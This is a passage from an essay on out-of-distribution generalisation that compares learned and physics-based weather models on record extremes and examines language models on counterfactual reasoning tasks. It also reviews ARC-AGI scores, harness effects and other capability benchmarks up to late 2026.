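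Both forecasts use the right equations, so knowing the structure of a domain does not remove the problem. Large networks have it too. D'Amour and colleagues trained several copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random numbers that set the starting weights. The copies' accuracy was about equal on photographs from familiar types of camera but varied much more on photographs from a type missing from the training data. A hospital with that camera could not have used the ordinary test scores to choose a good copy.

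### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Before the launch in 2008, engineers compared 50 million common search terms with 1,152 data points from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and kept the 45 terms that fitted best. With so many candidates, some were bound to match for reasons unrelated to flu. The engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which is played during flu season.

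Google Flu Trends largely missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season. Google revised the system, but from August 2011 it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, and in early 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (David Lazer and colleagues, 2014) reported that the system's average error was 0.486, compared with 0.311 for a simple projection from the CDC's slightly out-of-date reports. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232.

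Google Flu Trends had no model of how flu spreads or why people search for it. Somebody with a fever might search for "flu symptoms", but so might a healthy person who had read an alarming headline. Google had also changed its search engine to suggest more health-related terms, which may have increased the number of such searches and so changed the relationship between searches and illness.

The projection that beat Google's system did not model the spread of flu either, so statistics alone does not explain the failure. The projection had the advantage of recent, direct measurements, and the combined figure shows that the searches still contained useful information.

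### Breaking weather records

Weather provides a better comparison, because equations and learned models forecast the same atmosphere. A physics-based model starts from current conditions and calculates what the laws of motion and heat imply, one short step at a time. A learned model is a network trained on decades of past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physics-based model. It predicts the weather 6 or 12 hours ahead and then uses its own prediction as the starting point for the next step. (Learned models therefore still owe something to physics, through both their training data and their starting conditions.)

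Learned models have forecast ordinary weather very well. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) mention in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90% of 1,380 measures. But these measures are averages over the whole globe and all the days tested, and record-breaking weather contributes very little to them.

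In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested the records separately. They divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 244,450 cells and found each cell's highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind for each calendar month over the years 1979 to 2017. They then looked for values beyond those limits in 2018 and 2020. In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so these were not all separate events.

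Across all weather in 2020, the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly had smaller errors than ECMWF's model. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, ECMWF's model was better at nearly every lead time, with the biggest advantage in forecasts a few days ahead. The learned models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft limit near the most extreme value in their training data. ECMWF's model had a nearly constant error on cold records, whatever the margin.

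### Choosing cases by their outcome

Testing forecasts only on record-breaking days can make a good forecast look bad, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose the record is 40°C, and each day has a 90% chance of reaching 38°C and a 10% chance of reaching 43°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 38.5°C, but it is 4.5 degrees too low whenever the record is broken. A forecaster who said 43°C every day would be exactly right on the record-breaking days and wrong on all the others.

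The dilemma matters here because GraphCast and similar models learn by reducing their average error, which pushes them towards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Zhang and colleagues took several steps to deal with it. They reported errors for all days as well as for the records, and they counted false alarms as well as missed records. They also compared GraphCast with ECMWF's model on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one then occurred, and ECMWF's model still did better. This last check is the most convincing, because choosing cases by their forecasts puts a model that forecasts the average at much less of a disadvantage. It may still have favoured ECMWF's model slightly, since that model's forecasts helped determine which cases counted.

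Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, reached a different result with the same four models and forecast year. They first turned each single forecast into a set of probabilities, based on what had happened at that place when the model gave higher or lower values. If a model regularly forecasts 39°C before days that reach 42°C, this step corrects the mistake. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, even for thresholds as high as the old records. Their forecasts evidently contained more information about coming extremes than was apparent from the raw numbers. However, the correction used outcomes from the test year, so nobody could have issued the improved forecasts at the time.

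### Forecasts with probabilities

The learned models in Zhang and colleagues' study were also an older generation, as the climate scientist Leonardo Olivetti points out in Tandon's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (2026). Newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts for the same day, as centres using physics-based models have long done. If 5 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the ensemble implies a 10% chance of a new record, even if the average forecast is unremarkable.

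*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models with ECMWF's ensemble on the heat of 2022. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2, a learned model from Google, scored 24% better than ECMWF's ensemble. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

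A standard statistical correction closed much of that gap, reducing ECMWF's share of missed records to between 9% and 16%. The corrected ensemble still had a worse Brier score than WeatherNext 2 because it now forecast too many records.

Some of the "records" in Wessel and colleagues' comparison may have been within WeatherNext 2's training range. They defined a record as a value beyond anything from 1979 to 2017, but the version of the model behind the archived forecasts for 2022 had trained on data up to 2021. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Beyond the record* by counting only values beyond those of 1979 to 2021. The four learned ensembles they tested still beat ECMWF's on heat and cold at almost every lead time from 2 to 10 days. For heat, the learned ensembles' advantage grew as records were broken by larger margins, partly because ECMWF's ensemble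 forecast too many very large records. For wind, their advantage shrank with larger margins and longer lead times.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also re-examined the older models' 2020 forecasts and found that changing only the dataset used as the true weather could reverse the ranking. They used grid cells of 1.5 degrees, about 170 km across at the equator, and averaging over such large areas hides many sharp local peaks.

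In November 2026 Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies and concluded that physics-based models still have the advantage on record-breaking events. But only a handful of those studies covered such events, and the review left out preprints, including the two October studies of learned ensembles. Zhang and colleagues seem to be right that the older models handled records badly. They also expected the newer probabilistic models to have similar trouble, but the evidence on heat now goes against that expectation.

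### Hiding the strongest storms

A temperature that has never occurred in Oslo may be common in Madrid, and a global model trains on data from both cities, so a local record may still fall within the range of its training data. To find out whether a model can go beyond everything in its training data, researchers have to control what it trains on.

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, can predict tropical cyclones stronger than those it was trained on. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centre, so the team removed every training example with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This excluded roughly all Category 3 to 5 storms. They then tested the model on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest kind, with pressures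 below 970 hectopascals.

A version trained on all the data forecast strong storms fairly well, though it made them somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the version trained without strong storms, central pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When started from a storm that was already very strong, that version predicted that the storm would weaken. Another version did well after losing the same number of examples at random, so a shortage of data did not cause the failure. The version trained without strong storms also forecast ordinary weather as well as the others did, so an average score would not have revealed the problem.

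This version's training data did include winter storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help, probably because wind and pressure are related differently in such storms. When the team removed strong cyclones from only the Atlantic or only the western Pacific, the model could still forecast many of the strongest storms there by combining what it had learned about strong cyclones in the other ocean with what it had learned about weather in that one. However, it matched the fully trained version on only 3 of the 13 Pacific storms.

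The same distinction may explain one of the best-known successes of a learned weather model. In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. The city's airport received 144 mm, about a year and a half's worth of rain, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared forecasts of average rainfall over a 100 km by 100 km square around Dubai.

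| | Highest 12-hour rainfall |
|---|---|
| Previous maximum, 1979–2021 | 33 mm |
| The storm of April 2024 | 60 mm |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | about 41 mm |
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | 55 mm |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | about 25 mm |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 mm |

GraphCast went far above the local maximum. The researchers attribute this to "translocation", meaning that the model had learned from similar storms in other parts of the northern hemisphere, many of them with as much rain or more. They showed that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depended on conditions across a large part of the globe, which makes the explanation plausible. A direct test would have required training GraphCast again without those storms, and that was too expensive. (ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm fairly well.)

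FuXi's figures suggest that not every underestimate is a failure to extrapolate. Its five-day forecast stayed below the old maximum, but its one-day forecast easily exceeded it. The researchers think the five-day figure was low mostly because FuXi smooths out small features in longer forecasts. GraphCast also smoothed its forecasts. For five other storms with 90 to 100 mm of rain, its five-day forecasts gave only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm.

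Some evidence suggests that a learned model can go a little beyond its training data. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained a model called StormGen on rainfall in southeast Texas. They withheld the storms with the most extreme combinations of length and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, and then gave the model the start of each one. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the generated continuations were within a factor of 1.25 of both the real length and peak intensity. But the team had instructed the model to generate an extreme storm, so the result does not show that it would have identified Harvey as dangerous from its first few hours. The result is still useful to an engineer who wants to test a drainage system.

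### Cyclone tracks and peak winds

Newer models have since been tested on real cyclones that formed after their training. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared ECMWF's ensemble with FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on the storms of 2025. For each storm, the study took 49 forecasts from each system and measured how densely the predicted positions clustered around the storm's actual position. FGN did better on about 90% of 41 storms. The study left out another 12 storms because too few forecasts contained a cyclone that matched the real one.

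FGN still underestimated the peak winds, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within about 10% of the reference value. A model could plausibly forecast a cyclone's path better than its peak winds if the large-scale winds around the cyclone mostly determine its path. Those winds are not rare, even when the cyclone is, so a model can forecast an extreme storm's path from familiar conditions, whereas the peak winds are what make the storm extreme.

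FGN's storms may have been too weak because the model learned an error in its training data, rather than because it could not go beyond that data. ERA5 itself makes cyclones too weak, and FGN's winds resembled ERA5's even after further training on ECMWF's more detailed data. FGN did learn how wind and pressure are related. After Chalumeau and colleagues adjusted for the overall weakness of its storms, the correlation between the two was −0.83, close to the −0.88 in the reference data. FGN learned this relationship even though its training scored each quantity at each place separately and so did not directly reward getting the relationship right.

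Forecasters can combine learned and physics-based models. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes hybrids in which a learned model forecasts the large-scale flow and continually pulls a physics-based model towards that forecast, while the physics-based model works out the local detail. Messori and colleagues report that a related approach gave useful warning of 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead in the July 2023 floods in northern China. It used a regional physics-based model that took the surrounding weather from Pangu-Weather. When the same model took the surrounding weather from a global physics-based model, it gave useful warning 3 days ahead.

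### Familiar problems with something changed

Weather forecasting can test whether a learned model handles new combinations and ranges of conditions, but not whether it handles new rules, because the laws of the atmosphere stay the same. Anyone can test a language model on new rules by stating them in a sentence.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave models familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules. The tasks included chess with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped, and addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so that 27 + 62 equals 100 instead of 89. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at adding two-digit numbers in the usual base 10 and clearly worse in base 9, although the only difference in method is when to carry. The researchers used simpler questions to check that the models understood the changed rules. The models generally did better than chance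 on the main tasks, so they were not just repeating memorised answers, but they depended heavily on familiar conditions. Most people would also be slower in base 9, though a careful person with a pencil could get every sum right.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and varied the names and numbers without changing the steps needed to solve them. Many models became less accurate, especially when the numbers changed, but the strongest hardly did. Adding an irrelevant remark reduced accuracy more, by up to 65%, and by about 17.5 percentage points for o1-preview, one of the best models at the time. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small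 ones. School problems rarely include unnecessary numbers, so a model could learn the shortcut of using every number it is given.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on longer problems, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so adding discs makes the puzzle much longer without changing its rules. Models that wrote out their reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved small versions but failed completely by about ten discs. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct procedure made little difference.

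Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with the model Claude Opus. He later said it had started as a joke, but it made some serious points. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs takes 32,767 moves, too many for the models to write out within their output limits, but they could write a short program that produced all the moves. The larger versions of another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, had no solution.

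*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated some of the tests. Models could solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, which takes only 255 moves, so the length limit does not fully explain their failures.

Small errors may account for much of the rest. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 77% chance of completing the 255 moves for eight discs without a mistake, a 36% chance of completing the 1,023 moves for ten, and practically no chance with fifteen. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson and colleagues reported solving the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes over a million moves. They asked a language model for one move at a time and used votes among repeated answers to catch mistakes. People had supplied the strategy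 and the division into steps, so the result is not evidence that the model could have planned the solution. It does show that a model can follow the rule correctly at almost every step and still fail a long puzzle.

Developers have since replaced the models in all these tests, so the results are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do. High scores on the same problems would also be weak evidence, because newer models may have trained on the published questions. Familiar wording still seemed to help in 2026, when GPT-5.5 did better on Astorga and colleagues' questions about cause and effect if the variables had medical names instead of meaningless ones. Puzzles such as ARC test adaptation to new rules more directly, because the solver has to work out a new rule from a few examples.

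### Testing combinations, ranges and rules

To test a model on new combinations, researchers can keep both parts in the training data and remove only the examples that pair them, as Sun and colleagues did by removing strong Atlantic cyclones. The existing evidence is fairly encouraging, but it comes from one early model and two oceans. A fuller test would remove many pairings, such as heavy rain in deserts or late frosts in warm regions, and compare each model with a copy trained on all the data. If the difference in performance stayed small for pairings chosen at random, translocation would be a general ability rather than a chance result for a few storms.

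Testing whether a model can predict events stronger than any it has seen requires removing the strongest events in every region from its training data. The most useful experiment would repeat the cyclone test with a modern ensemble like FGN, using several cut-offs for storm strength. Real Category 5 storms are scarce, but a physics-based climate model could generate thousands for training and testing. If the ensemble's errors grew steadily above each cut-off, and the strongest storm it could predict changed with the cut-off, the critics would be right about extrapolation. If a copy trained on all the storms made the same errors, smoothing or faulty data would be the more likely cause.

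To test how weather models handle new rules, researchers could simulate a planet that rotates at a different speed. In a physics-based model, they would only have to change one number. A learned model would need either a usable description of the change or some days of weather from the new planet, and the researchers could measure how many days of weather it needed to match the physics-based model.

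To test a language model, researchers could invent a system of arithmetic after its training had ended, check that the model could state the rules, and give it sums with the same number of steps as ordinary ones. Equal accuracy in both systems would be good evidence that it was applying the rules rather than reciting familiar answers. Any such test has to state the new rule or provide examples of it, because nobody can forecast correctly under a rule that has changed without any sign. A program that used the old equations would also make wrong predictions about a planet that followed new ones.

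## Are general learning methods reaching more general problems?

Supporters of statistical learning see a pattern in failures like those on record heat, base 9 and long puzzles. Critics pick out a problem that learning from data supposedly cannot solve, and some years later a learned system solves it. As an induction, the argument goes like this:

1. Critics have often said that some kind of problem needs more than learning from data, such as explicit rules or built-in knowledge.
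2. Systems trained on data have later solved many of these problems.
3. So they will probably solve the problems that critics now consider out of reach.

Language models now cope fairly well with several problems that critics doubted statistical learning could handle. Chomsky thought probability was useless for judging new sentences, and Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that learning would make a network systematic. Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that learned language only by intercepting messages, and expected it to fail when somebody asked for a coconut catapult. Sutton draws a similar lesson from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

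An induction from past successes can easily look stronger than it is, because people remember the problems that learned systems went on to solve and nobody keeps a list of the rest. In *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, Marcus complains that OpenAI announced which mathematical problems its model had solved but not which it had tried and failed to solve, leaving "a numerator without a denominator". A list of successes is weaker evidence than predictions that critics wrote down before a test with a definite score.

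The argument also needs a fixed definition of "the same method". If statistical learning includes every change that works, no result could count against it. A reasonable requirement is that the system's abilities come from adjusting weights to data, and that nobody writes in rules for the particular subject.

### From one model per task to one for many

Until the late 2010s, a learned system normally did one job. IBM's translator could not filter spam, and Banko and Brill's classifiers could only choose between words like "then" and "than". Anyone with a new task had to collect examples of it and train another model.

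Even the most celebrated systems were narrow. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the example of OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. The system could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably.

A large language model does many jobs with one set of weights. Developers achieved this by training on far more text, adding reinforcement learning on a growing range of tasks, and letting models write out their reasoning before answering. The models still learn by gradient descent, but because these changes were made together, we can't tell from this history how much of the new breadth comes from the learning method and how much from training on more kinds of task.

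General learning methods now extend to robot control. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, in September 2026. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Astra was briefly the top-rated model on a test of robot control, ahead of models built for that purpose. Earlier language models mostly gave a robot general instructions, whereas Astra specified the exact positions of the gripper. But it paused for seconds before each movement, which is too slow for most real tasks.

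### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, the text it receives, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and OpenAI drew attention to it with GPT-3 in 2020. Given the prompt "lamp 4, table 5, window", a capable model continues with 6, the number of letters in "window". Given "lamp p, table e, window", it continues with "w", the last letter.

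Training a network to predict text tends to produce this ability. Many web pages contain glossaries, price lists and tables in which the next entry follows a pattern set earlier on the same page. A network that can pick up the pattern from the page will predict the next entry better than one that relies only on what is usual across all pages. Over enough pages, gradient descent therefore favours weights that let the network learn from the text it is given.

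In-context learning makes it harder to say which cases are out-of-domain. A spam filter's training distribution consists of messages, but a language model's also includes many small tasks, each with its own rule. A rule that never appeared in training can therefore still be in-domain if training included many rules of that kind. Lampinen and colleagues' network worked in a similar way when it found the causes in systems that were new to it.

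### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

Chollet distinguishes skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Suppose two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. They are equally skilled, but the first is a million times more efficient with experience. Chollet identifies intelligence with this efficiency. Very roughly, each task contributes

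skill × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience),

and the measure of intelligence is an average of this over some range of tasks. A task has a high difficulty of generalising if the system must handle situations unlike those it has met.

Developers can therefore make a program more skilled in two ways, by building in knowledge or by adding data. To illustrate the second, Chollet imagines a program with a vast store of game situations and a good action for each. Like the learner that copied the nearest entry in the handshake table, it finds the most similar stored situation and copies the action. With unlimited data it could master any video game, but the extra data would not make it better at generalising.

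In the same paper, Chollet introduced a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC (now ARC-AGI-1). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second with every square correct. In one puzzle, the first grid contains a red shape and a blue shape with a gap between them, and in the second grid the red shape has moved until it touches the blue one. A rule such as "move the red shape three squares" may fit one pair, but it will fail on a grid with a wider gap.

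Solving the puzzles requires no language or facts about the world, only basic ideas such as objects, contact, symmetry and counting. Every puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them.

Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to tackle ARC. He suggested program synthesis, in which a system uses a human-written language of basic operations to search for a short program that fits the examples. He allowed, however, that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalise better.

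### From 3% to 100%

At first, Chollet's suggestion seemed right. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and similar programs led for the next three years. In 2024, networks reached 53.5% with test-time training, adjusting their weights on a puzzle's examples before answering. Then OpenAI's o1 and o3, which wrote out long chains of reasoning, began to do well without a system built for ARC. The test's second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025 with puzzles that take people about five minutes on average, instead of 30 seconds.

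The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, explains that the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or select a square. Nobody explains the controls or the aim, so the player has to experiment.

The score depends on how many actions the model takes. If a typical successful person finishes a level in 10 actions and the model takes 20, the model scores (10/20)² = 25% for that level. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. A score of 100% means the model finished every level of every game about as efficiently as a typical successful player, or more efficiently.

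The table shows the scores of some leading models. The o3 score comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025), and the rest come from ARC Prize, mostly from its *Results* page.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Best model at launch | – | 0.5% | – |
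| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Some critics had treated the early failures as permanent. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) said that large networks' persistent difficulty with ARC was exactly what its analysis of their design predicted. The scores since then are strong evidence against that analysis. They also support the induction better than the older examples do, because the prediction was made before the results and the test had a fixed scoring method.

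*ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models answering without extended reasoning still did badly in 2026, even on the first version of ARC. So Chollet was largely right about the methods of 2019. The methods that succeeded added a great deal of computation when answering, but they still met the requirement that nobody write in the rules of each puzzle.

Explicit search is also still useful. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. The network that won the 2025 competition had scored 24%, and the two combined scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. That is a good result for so little computation, though far below the leading models.

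### Two ways of running the same model

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember. ARC-AGI-3's two setups use different harnesses. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action and kept only its moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. A single grid has 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square, the model had access to no more than 42 past grids. A person takes about 50 actions to complete one level of one game.

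The adapted setup keeps the reasoning from one action to the next and summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the 25 public games, these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average person in ARC Prize's trials would have scored 48% on those games. (ARC Prize's statement that people can solve all of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.)

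Some harnesses contain strategies for the games themselves, so scores achieved with them show little about a model's ability to learn. On a variant of one game, such a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, rules out such harnesses but accepts general settings that every customer can use and that weren't developed for the test.

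This distinction seems right. Keeping a model's earlier thoughts gives it no information about a game, so the adapted score better measures whether it can learn one. The standard score also depends on how well the model writes notes to itself, a skill that many practical tasks require. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* maintains that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

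In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the test's designers, who had expected that even a model that could finish the games would need many more actions than people. In the standard setup, where it could keep only notes, it wrote them in its own shorthand. For example, it recorded that it was at (24,20) on turn 5, carrying nothing and facing west. It also recorded how the objects in a game affected each other.

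In April 2026, when the best scores were still below 1%, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that Chollet would consider any rapid improvement real progress towards AGI. Alberto's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Chollet later called Astra a step change. ARC Prize agrees that Astra made meaningful progress on generalisation, but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Unlike most jobs, the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and involve no chance.

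### Does more training remove unfamiliar cases?

Even before Astra, ARC Prize suspected that developers had found a way round its earlier tests. A developer can ask a model to invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. A private puzzle with a new rule will then resemble many the model has practised. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering.

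This shows that Gemini had been trained on ARC puzzles, but those could have come from the hundreds that had been public since 2019, so it doesn't establish that Google trained Gemini on millions more. ARC Prize's analysis also doesn't rule out similar practice for Astra. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, so practice on copies of the public games would have helped only if it taught something more general.

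Other models' scores suggest that doing well on the puzzles does not guarantee doing well on the games. According to ARC Prize, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.44%. Differences in setup may explain part of this gap. With little reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% in the standard setup and 98.0% in the adapted one.

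Wider training probably has both of the disputed effects. It removes out-of-domain cases by making rules that once looked new into familiar examples, and it moves the boundary to kinds of task that training did not include. How much this boundary matters depends on the user. A firm whose accounts resemble those of many other firms may never reach it, but a scientist studying an unknown organism may be beyond it from the start.

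Chollet's definition supports a similar objection to claims about Astra's efficiency. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes in a new game but not its enormous earlier training, while the 2019 formula counts both. By that standard, Astra may be a quick learner that developers produced very inefficiently. But the same training is also used for translation, programming and robot control, so the training cost per task falls as the number of tasks grows. Using the model is also getting cheaper. If ARC Prize's totals cover all 55 games in the set it uses for commercial models, the best adapted run cost about $340 a game in September and $75 in November. People in the trials received about $13 for each game they attempted.

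### Paid work, long tasks and easy questions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that ARC may measure little beyond an aptitude for grid games. Chollet, who created ARC, acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had shown whether ARC scores predicted anything else.

Marcus makes a broader objection in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*. He calls it a fallacy of composition to infer that a system will succeed at all kinds of thinking because it succeeds at some. He thinks mathematics and programming are special because a program can check the answers and developers can generate endless correct examples. He thinks neither is possible for a military strategy. The ARC games share both features, so Astra's results on them fit Marcus's explanation as well as they fit the induction.

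The Remote Labor Index is a better test of whether learning works only where a program can check the answer. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often a client would find an AI agent's work at least as good as the human professional's, which is usually a matter of judgement. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This would be hard to explain if learning were limited in that way, although the best model still fell short on almost three projects in five.

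Anthropic's comparison also gives GPT-6 Astra about 21%, half of Fable's score, even though Astra had almost perfect results on the ARC games. Among the strongest models, scores on the games therefore no longer help much in predicting which will do better at paid work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* collects reports of a similar unevenness in GPT-6.2 Astra from users who found it brilliant at very hard problems but poor at working out what they wanted. These reports are anecdotes, but they describe a failing that ARC would not detect.

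METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 it was about an hour on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. In November 2026 METR put it at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A 50% success rate is enough only for someone who can test the result and try again.

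Reliability is still a problem on much easier tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when a question counted only if the model got it right every time, over repeated tries and slightly altered versions.

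The drop suggests that many of the errors are occasional slips on questions the models can answer, or failures on particular wordings, rather than a fixed set of questions they can't answer. A model that always failed on the same 3% of questions would score 97% by either measure, while a model with a random 3% chance of error on each try would answer only 86% of questions correctly on all five tries. But visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text, so some of the weakness is more specific to vision.

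### Results that would count against the induction

New tests alone will not settle whether training eliminates unfamiliar cases or only replaces them with others. Designers choose tasks that current models fail, so low early scores are almost guaranteed and don't show that models are back at the beginning. The best early scores were 3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-4, which Alberto expects in early 2027, will have the same problem.

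A fairer test would use new kinds of task that the designers had not tried on any model, and give them only to models that had already finished training. If the induction is sound, first scores on such tests should rise from year to year. If they stayed near zero and rose only after developers could train on similar tasks, the critics would be right that developers were adding skills one at a time. OpenAI mentions a small piece of such evidence, that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the period covered by the model's training data. But the game is a sequel, so much of it may have been familiar.

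Marcus's explanation would gain support if scores kept rising in mathematics, programming and games while the Remote Labor Index stayed near 40% for several generations of models. If METR's trend continues, time horizons will reach 40 hours, a normal working week, in about January 2027, and 160 hours around that August. A delay of a few months would mean little, but it would seriously weaken the induction if the trend flattened while companies kept increasing the computation and range of tasks in training. It would also seriously weaken any claim to general competence if models approached 100% on single tries but still lost ten points or more when they had to be consistent.

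The most direct experiment would be to train a second copy of a leading model on data without any puzzles or games, then test both copies on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Sun and colleagues did something similar when they trained a weather model on data without strong cyclones, but only a large developer could afford to do this with a leading model. If the second copy still learned the games about as quickly as people do, its ability would have come from learning in general. If its score fell to around 1%, practice on similar tasks would be the better explanation for the first copy's performance.

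## How much of the recent success depends on rules?

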